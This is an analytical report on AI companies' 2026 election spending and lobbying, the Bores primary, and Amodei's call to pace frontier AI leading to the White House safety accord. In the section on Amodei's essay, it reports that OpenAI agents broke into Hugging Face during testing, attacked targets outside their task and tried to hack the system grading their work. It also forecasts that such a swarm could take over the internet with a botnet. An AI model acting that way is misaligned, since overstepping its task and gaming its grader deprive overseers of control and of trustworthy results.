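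Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First Action, a non-profit organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code. Such groups can take part in elections as long as politics is not their main activity, and they generally do not have to name their donors. Public First Action funds three super PACs, which must report their donors, but the filings may show only that the money came from the non-profit. By the end of June, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's first donation made up about a quarter of that.

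The public knows about Anthropic's donations because the company announced them. In July, Anthropic (2026) said that Public First Action could not use either of the company's two $20 million gifts to influence the election of any candidate. Its February announcement had not mentioned this condition, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the first gift as support for a group backing candidates. The condition may have had little effect on the elections. If Public First Action would otherwise have spent other donations on public education, Anthropic's money freed those donations for campaign advertising.

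Anthropic and its staff also put money into politics in other ways.

| Route | Amount | Can it pay for election campaigns? | How the public finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action | $40 million | Not directly | Anthropic announced them |
| Amodei's personal gift to the Public First super PAC | $1 million | Yes | Election filings |
| AnthroPAC, a committee that employees fund | Up to $5,000 per employee a year | Yes, including gifts to candidates | Election filings |
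| Anthropic's federal lobbying | More than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026 | No | Quarterly lobbying reports |

The details about Amodei's gift come from the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026), and those about AnthroPAC come from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

### What the networks want from Congress

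The two networks disagree mainly about preemption. Leading the Future wants a single national framework that would override state AI laws. Public First Action has fought attempts to override them, although Carson accepts that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) likewise opposed preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. By July it also wanted the government to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine them for unsafe practices and block dangerous models.

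Their positions overlap more than their advertising suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that both support some safeguards, including protections for children online. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, said the group supported the milder version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed. The group still spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a sponsor of the act, largely because he had pushed for a stricter version.

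### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, ran in the June Democratic primary for a safely Democratic congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future began advertising against him in December 2025 through Think Big, its super PAC for Democratic races. One early advertisement attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir, which had a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. Wright's *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations* quotes the narrator: "ICE is powered by Bores' tech."

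Bores said he had never worked on the ICE contract and had left Palantir because of it. Think Big refused his campaign's demand to stop running the advertisement. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) notes that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of Leading the Future's backers. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to the network's Republican arm, not to Think Big.

Leading the Future's immigration message against Bores was probably more persuasive to Manhattan Democrats than one about safety reports would have been, but it gave voters little idea of why an AI group opposed him. The group's Republican arm, American Mission, also ran advertisements in Texas that did not mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

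Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by more than two to one. Tallies differ slightly, but Arizona Capitol Times (2026) puts the support from three AI-focused groups at nearly $19 million. Most of it came from Public First's network, and some came from a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen (City & State, 2026). During a televised debate, three of the five commercials in one break were about Bores (Fortune, 2026). Think Big's ad said corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. The other two supported him, and one of them used a robotic voice to play an AI super PAC "designed to destroy Alex Bores".

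Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race* (Saltonstall and Seltz, 2026) gives the election-night count as 40,106 to 35,822. By that count, outside groups spent more than $500 supporting Bores for every vote he received.

### Why Bores lost

Bores may have lost the election because of Leading the Future's attacks, but Lasher had other advantages. Governor Kathy Hochul and Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, endorsed him. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg, for whom Lasher had worked, spent $10 million supporting him, according to Gothamist. In an AARP poll, voters over 50 preferred Lasher by 32% to 21%, and 88% considered the city's cost of living a serious problem.

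The attacks may have helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future became involved and that the backlash had lifted him close to victory. Polls from March give only a rough check on this account. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that Public First's poll had Bores at 20%, while Leading the Future's had him at 11%. Each group had a reason to publish a poll that made its own campaign look successful.

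Bores clearly gained support after March, but the cause is hard to identify because so much happened at once. His supporters' spending rose from about $600,000 to nearly $19 million. The fight brought him national news coverage, and voters would have learned more about the candidates in any case. A similar race without AI money would be a useful comparison, but *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes this as the only race by then in which both sides had fought directly.

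The winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on new data centres, so Leading the Future did not get a representative who opposed AI regulation. Dean Ball, who was about to become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that it was not "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have backed Bores, according to an article reposted by Encode AI. Public First also failed to elect the prominent advocate it wanted. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

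### The November results

Both networks had good records going into the general election. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races, and CNBC reported that every candidate except Bores had won.

Win rates like these can be misleading because a group can raise its rate by supporting candidates who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future modelled itself on. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

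The AI networks spent much less on the general election than on the primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they put $50.7 million into the primaries, but that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

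Its largest spending on a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline".

Public First described the elections as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, so Public First's Republican candidates also did badly. Democrats won control of Congress, and Republicans would probably have struggled whatever AI groups spent. Local opposition to data centres was also strong, and voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. These results are better evidence of the political climate and views on data centres than of views on safety testing.

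### Spending on lobbyists

Lobbying Congress and federal agencies costs far less than an election campaign. In the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, both records at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, compared with $1.25 million for the chipmaker Nvidia, $2 million for Oracle and $5.99 million for Meta, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

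Anthropic spent $3.1 million on lobbying in 2025 and more than that in the first half of 2026. Even so, its gifts to Public First Action were about eleven times as large. This gap does not show that public campaigning mattered more to the company than private access, because a small team of lobbyists can meet many officials and a phone call from a chief executive costs almost nothing.

The spending figures also do not separate lobbying about safety from other lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists met officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, all of which took part in the June dispute over its models. The company also lobbied on defence purchasing, health care and funding for an Energy Department programme. A developer could lobby for a testing law and for its own sales in the same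 meeting, and its lobbying report would give one total for both.

Other companies increased their lobbying too. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports that lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI-related work in the first quarter, 36% more than a year earlier. More than 100 organisations hired lobbyists for the first time. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reports that the consumer group Public Citizen found that more than one in four federal lobbyists had worked on AI in 2025. Most of them represented corporate interests.

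### Anthropic's plan for the 2028 presidential election

In October 2026 Anthropic advertised for someone to run a "presidential engagement" programme. The team would offer AI policy education to candidates of both parties "on equal terms", prepare Anthropic's executives for those conversations, and plan for the party conventions and the transition to a new administration. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort* that the team would also manage the company's political funding.

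The plan makes strategic sense. In the study by Baumgartner and colleagues, the White House's position affected outcomes much more than lobbying resources did, and Anthropic had spent much of 2026 in conflict with the administration. Candidates who have not yet taken a position on AI may also be easier to persuade than a president who has.

Bruce Freed, president of the Center for Political Accountability, told Forlini that he had not seen such a formal programme before. He interpreted it as an attempt to shape or prevent regulation. Anthropic publicly asks for more regulation, so shaping it seems the more likely aim. A more specific problem is that the team that gives candidates policy advice also manages Anthropic's political money. A candidate may wonder whether rejecting the advice could affect donations, even if the company never suggests it.

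### Whether the money protects legislators

Adam Kovacevich, who leads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both networks were trying to send a signal to politicians. Leading the Future threatens to oppose legislators who push for AI rules without the industry's input, while Public First Action offers to support legislators who push for AI rules. Legislators have less reason to fear Leading the Future's opposition if they believe Public First Action will support them.

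The best evidence for this protection comes from North Carolina, where Public First spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee in her Democratic primary. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that the money had probably helped her, at a point when she led by little more than 1,000 votes and the race was heading for a recount. The advertising could have made the difference in a race that close, but so could almost anything else, and Bores lost despite having far more help.

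Other candidates, including Lasher and Doug Fiefia, supported AI safety laws and won without becoming the centre of an expensive fight between the networks. The White House had pressed Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He criticised AI super PACs during his campaign and won his state Senate race in June. Two wins are weak evidence, but they suggest that supporting a safety law is not especially dangerous for a politician. If so, legislators may need less protection than the safety groups assume.

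Spending can influence legislators without changing who wins, because some may avoid a subject for fear of being attacked over it. The cryptocurrency industry spent $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, and he lost. The Argument says this and similar campaigns probably made other candidates hesitant to support rules the industry disliked. Congress later passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million against Brown's return to the Senate, but he won, which should make candidates less afraid of the next threat. Votes on preemption in the new Congress will provide better evidence about the influence of AI money.

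### Whether it makes safety look like a company's cause

Anthropic's donations seem to have tied AI safety more closely to the company. News coverage presented the Bores race as a contest between Anthropic and OpenAI, although the known donor on the other side was Brockman, not OpenAI, and Anthropic said its own donations could not pay for campaigning. Lasher criticised both companies together. Some voters who favour regulation may therefore distrust a candidate because an AI company's allies support them.

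There is less evidence that the money has made safety a partisan issue. Public First Action has founders from both parties and supports candidates from both. The strongest partisan pressure probably came from Democrats who attacked technology companies in general. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with paid messages on this theme. One advertisement attacked a Republican candidate for her support from an AI super PAC. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies, so it has a reason to present the message as a winning one.

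The damage may also be limited because few voters know about the groups. Particle's *Tech-Backed Super PACs Top $100 Million* summarises a Politico poll in which 9% of 2,035 adults had heard of Leading the Future. Nearly two-thirds wanted strict congressional oversight of AI. Public First, the firm that conducted the poll, has no connection to the political group.

AI was a low priority for most voters. Blue Rose Research found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. A company's involvement probably matters more to legislators and journalists, who know who funds each group, than to the average voter.

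### The argument over corporate political money

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) objects to spending by both sides. The organisation, which campaigns for stricter election finance laws, counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms. It argues that such sums affect who can run for office and which policies officials support, and drown out people who cannot afford to compete. On this view, even if Anthropic sincerely wants safety laws, no company should have a far louder voice than ordinary citizens on how the government regulates it.

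The Center also says that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. The 2026 elections are weak evidence for this. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, who lost, but to another supporter of AI regulation. It also lost the competitive general election race on which it spent the most, and it had not persuaded Congress to override state laws. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But spending that fails to win an election can still distort what a campaign is about, as when an AI group attacked Bores over immigration.

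Anthropic's main defence is that it could not "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent vast sums. It says the rules it wants would increase scrutiny of companies like itself and apply only to developers of the most powerful models. It also cites a poll in which 69% of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Leading the Future also appeals to the public interest. Vlasto says the country urgently needs consistent national rules while the technology is still young.

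Anthropic can cite the polling against the charge that it is drowning out the public, because most people seem to want more regulation. But the polling does not show that they want Anthropic's version, and few have probably considered when a federal law should override a state one. Kovacevich also thinks Leading the Future might not exist if Anthropic had not promoted state laws. If he is right, each side's spending gives the other a reason to spend more, which makes it hard for either to stop first.

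The Campaign Legal Center's most ambitious proposal is to end the legal framework that allows unlimited election spending, which would require a Supreme Court reversal or a constitutional amendment. Its call for better disclosure is easier to meet, and Public First Action could begin by naming its donors, which requires no new law. Carson told CNBC that the donors included employees of OpenAI and Google, but the group has not published a list. Voters therefore cannot see who besides Anthropic is funding the group's campaign, even though Anthropic wants AI developers to be open about their safety practices.

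## The call for a slowdown and the White House accord of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, about seven weeks before the congressional elections, Dario Amodei publicly called on the AI industry to slow down. Seventeen days later, he signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House with President Trump and the leaders of five other companies. The accord included some of the checks he had asked for, but not the slowdown.

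### The argument for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei explained why he had changed his mind. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Using them to study dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He thought even another year or two of this research, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

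Recent developments had made the matter urgent for him. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He warned that, if unchecked, this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other development was the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In Amodei's account, a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that were unrelated to its task and that nobody had asked it to attack. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the system grading its work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers,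 and cause perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had happened to it, and acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

Amodei's 6 to 12 months is a personal forecast, and a reader who expects slower progress has less reason to accept his timetable. The rest of the argument does not depend on an exact date. If safety research is falling behind, extra time is useful whenever the danger arrives, provided companies spend it on safety, a condition Amodei accepted. By "pacing" he meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, rather than halting training.

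### Three steps, from one company to the world

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments did not have to take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models.
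2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The first step makes the others possible, because no company will slow down for long if it cannot tell whether its rivals are slowing down too. It is also the only step a company can take alone. Anthropic committed to it at once and had begun working with embedded evaluators by November.

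The second step may conflict with antitrust law. Competitors normally break the law when they agree to limit output, because such agreements tend to raise prices and protect established companies. A court could see an agreement among the leading developers to improve their models more slowly in much the same way. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

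### Support from rivals and rejection by the president

Altman replied on the day the essay appeared. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote, "Dario is right." Altman's reply was worth more than Musk's, which committed him to nothing, because outsiders can eventually find out whether OpenAI gave evaluators the promised access.

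Trump rejected the idea, first saying that pacing would give China an advantage, according to Grech's personal newsletter, *Dario Is Right* (2026). On 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Three days later, Grech noted that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had just endorsed.

Other critics doubted Amodei's motives or his method. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, agreed that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. In a summary for his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay the share sale. In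 *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) also interpreted the appeal in commercial terms, suggesting that a race to spend billions on ever larger models may be a poor sales pitch.

The suspicion has some basis in the essay. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and the leading company has the most to gain from an arrangement that keeps everyone in position. But a company about to sell shares takes a risk by telling investors that its main product should improve more slowly. The call for a slowdown is therefore weak evidence either way about Anthropic's sincerity. Admitting outside evaluators is somewhat better evidence of sincerity, since they may find something embarrassing.

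Karpf's objection to the method is harder to answer. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator at Anthropic can report that the company has broken a promise, but no official has to act on the report. Amodei had already partly accepted this point by asking governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, but a law requiring companies to admit evaluators would not settle what happens when they find a problem.

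In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), two writers for the Washington Monthly attacked the second step. They called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposed their own structure for safety talks between companies. Officials could take a middle course between a broad exemption and none by approving a specific agreement, such as a shared testing standard, and rejecting one that also fixed release dates or prices.

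Amodei was also under pressure from his own staff. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the essay came days after an Anthropic employee quit over the safety of the technology. The resignation may not have prompted the essay, which was long and could have been started well before then.

### What the companies signed

Six company leaders signed the accord with Trump on 29 September: Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Musk. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both joined the White House pledges of 2023, did not sign, although Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, also met Trump that day. The accord did include xAI, which had not joined those pledges.

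The document has a formal title, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and sets up four layers of checks inside each company:

- The company adopts "robust internal controls" to monitor its models and detect problems.
- An internal team reviews the models' safety.
- An "independent external auditor" assesses whether the controls work.
- A committee of the board of directors evaluates the reports from the internal and external reviewers.

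This arrangement resembles the way large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee of directors. In the United States, the law also governs financial auditing. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to set standards for auditors and inspect their work, and made executives criminally liable for knowingly certifying false reports. The accord has nothing equivalent. It contains no penalties, gives the government no part in reviewing the findings, and does not require anyone to publish them.

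The reports therefore go only to the board. Directors who read a worrying report could delay a model or replace a manager, and some no doubt would. But they are responsible for the company's success. Customers, competitors and legislators would not learn what the auditor had found. Secrecy alone would not make the reports ineffective. Bank supervisors' findings are also mostly confidential, but they go to an agency that can order the bank to change.

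Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had promised to. The Illinois law would have required several of them to undergo an outside audit from 2028 anyway. The companies therefore gave up little by agreeing to the accord, although it brings in auditors more than a year earlier and applies nationwide.

Unlike rules that apply only when a company releases a model, the accord's internal controls can cover work done before release, if the companies choose to apply them to it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, and recursive self-improvement also happens inside companies, on models the public has not seen.

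### How the accord compares with the essay

The table sets Amodei's requests beside the accord.

| What Amodei asked for on 12 September | What the accord provides |
|---|---|
| Slower improvement in AI capabilities | Nothing |
| Outside evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access | An outside auditor to assess whether internal controls work |
| Evaluators who report incidents | Reports to a committee of the company's own board |
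| A government requirement for all frontier companies | Voluntary steps, which "it may make sense to codify" over time |
| Common safety standards | The same four steps for each company, with no common standard for what the controls must achieve |
| Limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Nothing |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Nothing |

In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord "advocated similar steps" to those in his first essay. This overstates the similarity. Auditors and evaluators are both outsiders who can look inside, but an auditor normally answers a defined question, such as whether a control exists and works. An evaluator who is there every day can also notice a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

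The accord left out the second and third steps entirely. A company can carry out each of the four layers alone, so the accord raised no antitrust question and left Amodei's unanswered. The week before, during a visit by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. This was a small move towards Amodei's third step, and he later applauded it. Trump showed little interest in doing more. "Why would I want to do anything?" he asked on the day of the accord, arguing that the United States was leading.

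He also promised that day never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg, who had distanced Meta from calls for a slowdown, could sign without contradicting himself. In *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), he describes the accord as a set of principles on internal controls with several layers of auditing, and does not mention the pace of development.

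### Who wrote it

It is unclear who drafted the accord. Duball describes it as a pact made between the chief executives and Trump after a series of discussions between the administration and the companies. The White House evidently influenced the presentation. The American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents, lists the text as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and "Super Intelligence" is the name Trump insists on for AI. The contents are closer to what the companies would have chosen, since the accord includes much that they already did and nothing they had publicly opposed.

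Amodei may have contributed the idea of outside checks, but the accord could have included them without him. The Illinois law and the federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, already provided for outside auditors. On the day he signed, he told reporters that the technology "has very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion", which suggests that he had not obtained what he wanted. Earlier drafts or an account from someone involved in the talks would show whether the checks came from him.

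Trump posted the accord on his social media site that evening, but earlier in the month his administration had been keeping its framework for government testing of frontier models private. On 9 September, three days before Amodei's essay, a group of AI policy advocates told Trump in a *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the framework "must be public". The accord did not meet that request, because it covers how companies check themselves, not what the government tests.

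### Warner's bill and the case for a law

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to advance a bill requiring developers to give the government access to frontier models 45 days before release. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had led the 2025 effort to ban state AI laws, blocked it.

Trump's June executive order had asked companies for 30 days of access, while Warner's bill would have required 45. An earlier draft of the order had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Warner's figure fell between the two, so the length of access was less controversial than whether companies could refuse it.

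The bill would not have brought about the slowdown Amodei called for either. A company could keep training its next model while officials examined the previous one, and most of the 45 days could overlap with the company's own testing. But unlike the accord, the bill included a legal obligation and a review by someone outside the company.

Warner's bill would probably have failed even without the accord. Republicans controlled the Senate, the president opposed new restrictions, and even the bipartisan FRONTIER Act was stuck in committee. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, on the day of the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. In the study by Baumgartner and colleagues, groups seeking change had little chance when the White House opposed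 them. Cruz's objection does not show how other senators would have voted, but a majority would not have been enough, since the bill also needed Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

The accord could still weaken support for later bills. A legislator who would rather not vote on AI can now say that the companies have agreed to audits and deserve time to carry them out. The sentence about codifying the steps "over time" supports that argument, but supporters of a law can also quote it as an admission that one may be needed. If legislators who had favoured a bill then cited the accord as a reason to wait, that would be evidence that it was displacing legislation. The new Congress, with Democrats in control, will be a better test of this than the old one was.

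Experts were divided over the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the move towards a self-regulatory standard as "in many ways a positive step" but said other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. Libertarian support is unsurprising because the accord gives officials no new power over companies.

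### The task force and the December deadlines

Trump said on 29 September that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The administration's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo calling Anthropic a supply chain risk; Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders are major donors to the network that campaigned against strict AI laws; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025.

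The accord had set no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, and the White House published them on X that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists each company's commitments.

| What each company will do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a staff team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
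| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines make the promises easier to check than most of the 2023 pledges, because by New Year anyone can ask a company to name its auditor. The involvement of senior officials also makes it more awkward for a company to do nothing. But Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding", and a company that misses a date faces no penalty.

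The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A board committee could meet on 31 January to review compliance before an auditor who started a month earlier has reported. The 31 January deadline is also the least binding, since the companies promise only to "aim" to hold the meeting by then.

Auditors have complained that no one sets standards for them. An audit needs a standard to compare a company's conduct against. Under the December commitments, the companies will write their own minimum standards, a month after the deadline for hiring their auditors. A company with demanding standards could fail its audit while a careless rival with easy ones passed. Two auditors could also test the same model differently and reach opposite conclusions, and nobody would have the authority to decide which was right. The task force, a government institute or an independent professional body could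 set a common standard, but the commitments do not make anyone responsible for doing so.

### What Amodei asked for next

Amodei considered the accord insufficient. In his November essay he outlined a federal law that would require companies to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and set a pace for frontier development as a whole. Anthropic had already published a legislative proposal on model testing in June, when Amodei wrote that the company intended to back its proposals with substantial money. He still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, and argued that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI.

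He also took a firmer position on state laws than he had in 2025, when he accepted that a federal transparency standard might eventually replace them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which he wanted federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He added that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from being sued when it fails to take reasonable care. A developer mainly seeking to protect itself would have little reason to ask for either.

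Mowshowitz agreed with both positions but not with the strategy behind them. Amodei thinks that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices. He describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz accepted that this happens but objected that Anthropic also draws its rivals into a faster race towards superintelligence, while its own safety practices remain "woefully inadequate". Amodei conceded the point about speed, writing that being ahead gives a company more influence over others but also speeds up the field, and that Anthropic had made many mistakes in managing this tension.

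After signing a weak agreement, Amodei still publicly called for a strong law in his November essay. It is less clear whether legislators listen to him as closely now that his company has also endorsed self-policing.

### What brought the accord about

The essay, the break-ins and public anxiety all came before the accord, and they are hard to separate because they influenced one another. Amodei gave the Hugging Face incident as one of his two reasons for writing the essay, and news of the incident and the essay presumably made the public more anxious.

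The timing suggests that the essay influenced the accord. The essay prompted Altman to endorse outside scrutiny within hours, and the accord followed in under three weeks. Having just asked for evaluators, the industry would have found it hard to refuse auditors. But Trump had dismissed the essay's premise as a conspiracy two days after it came out, and the accord contains none of its distinctive proposals. That leaves audits and internal controls, which already had other supporters. The White House had also been discussing rules for frontier models with most of the same companies in August, before Amodei published the essay.

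The break-ins better explain the accord's terms, since controls, monitoring teams and auditors are a natural response to companies losing track of their own agents' actions. The incidents also gave executives a reason to accept checks without conceding Amodei's larger argument. OpenAI halted a model's rollout the day before the signing, which suggests that at least one company was already holding back for its own reasons.

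Public anxiety is the best explanation for Trump's part in the accord. Rugaber and colleagues describe the meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about the technology, and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that calls for tighter guardrails were mounting. The elections were five weeks away. Trump also announced that the companies would do more to win over communities opposed to data centres, by helping to pay for local schools or reducing energy costs. This mattered to voters but was unrelated to rogue agents or recursive self-improvement. If Trump had been responding mainly to the safety argument, he would have had less reason to include it, or to promise on the same day that he would never slow the technology down.

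There would probably still have been some kind of agreement that autumn without the essay. The essay may have made outside auditors harder to leave out, and it gave Trump a reason to show that voluntary checks were enough. It also did Anthropic less harm than its refusal of the Pentagon's terms had. Trump insulted the idea, but there is no sign that he punished the company for it, and Amodei was at the White House two weeks later. In September Amodei was asking for a policy that Trump could simply decline, not refusing something the government wanted, as he had in February.
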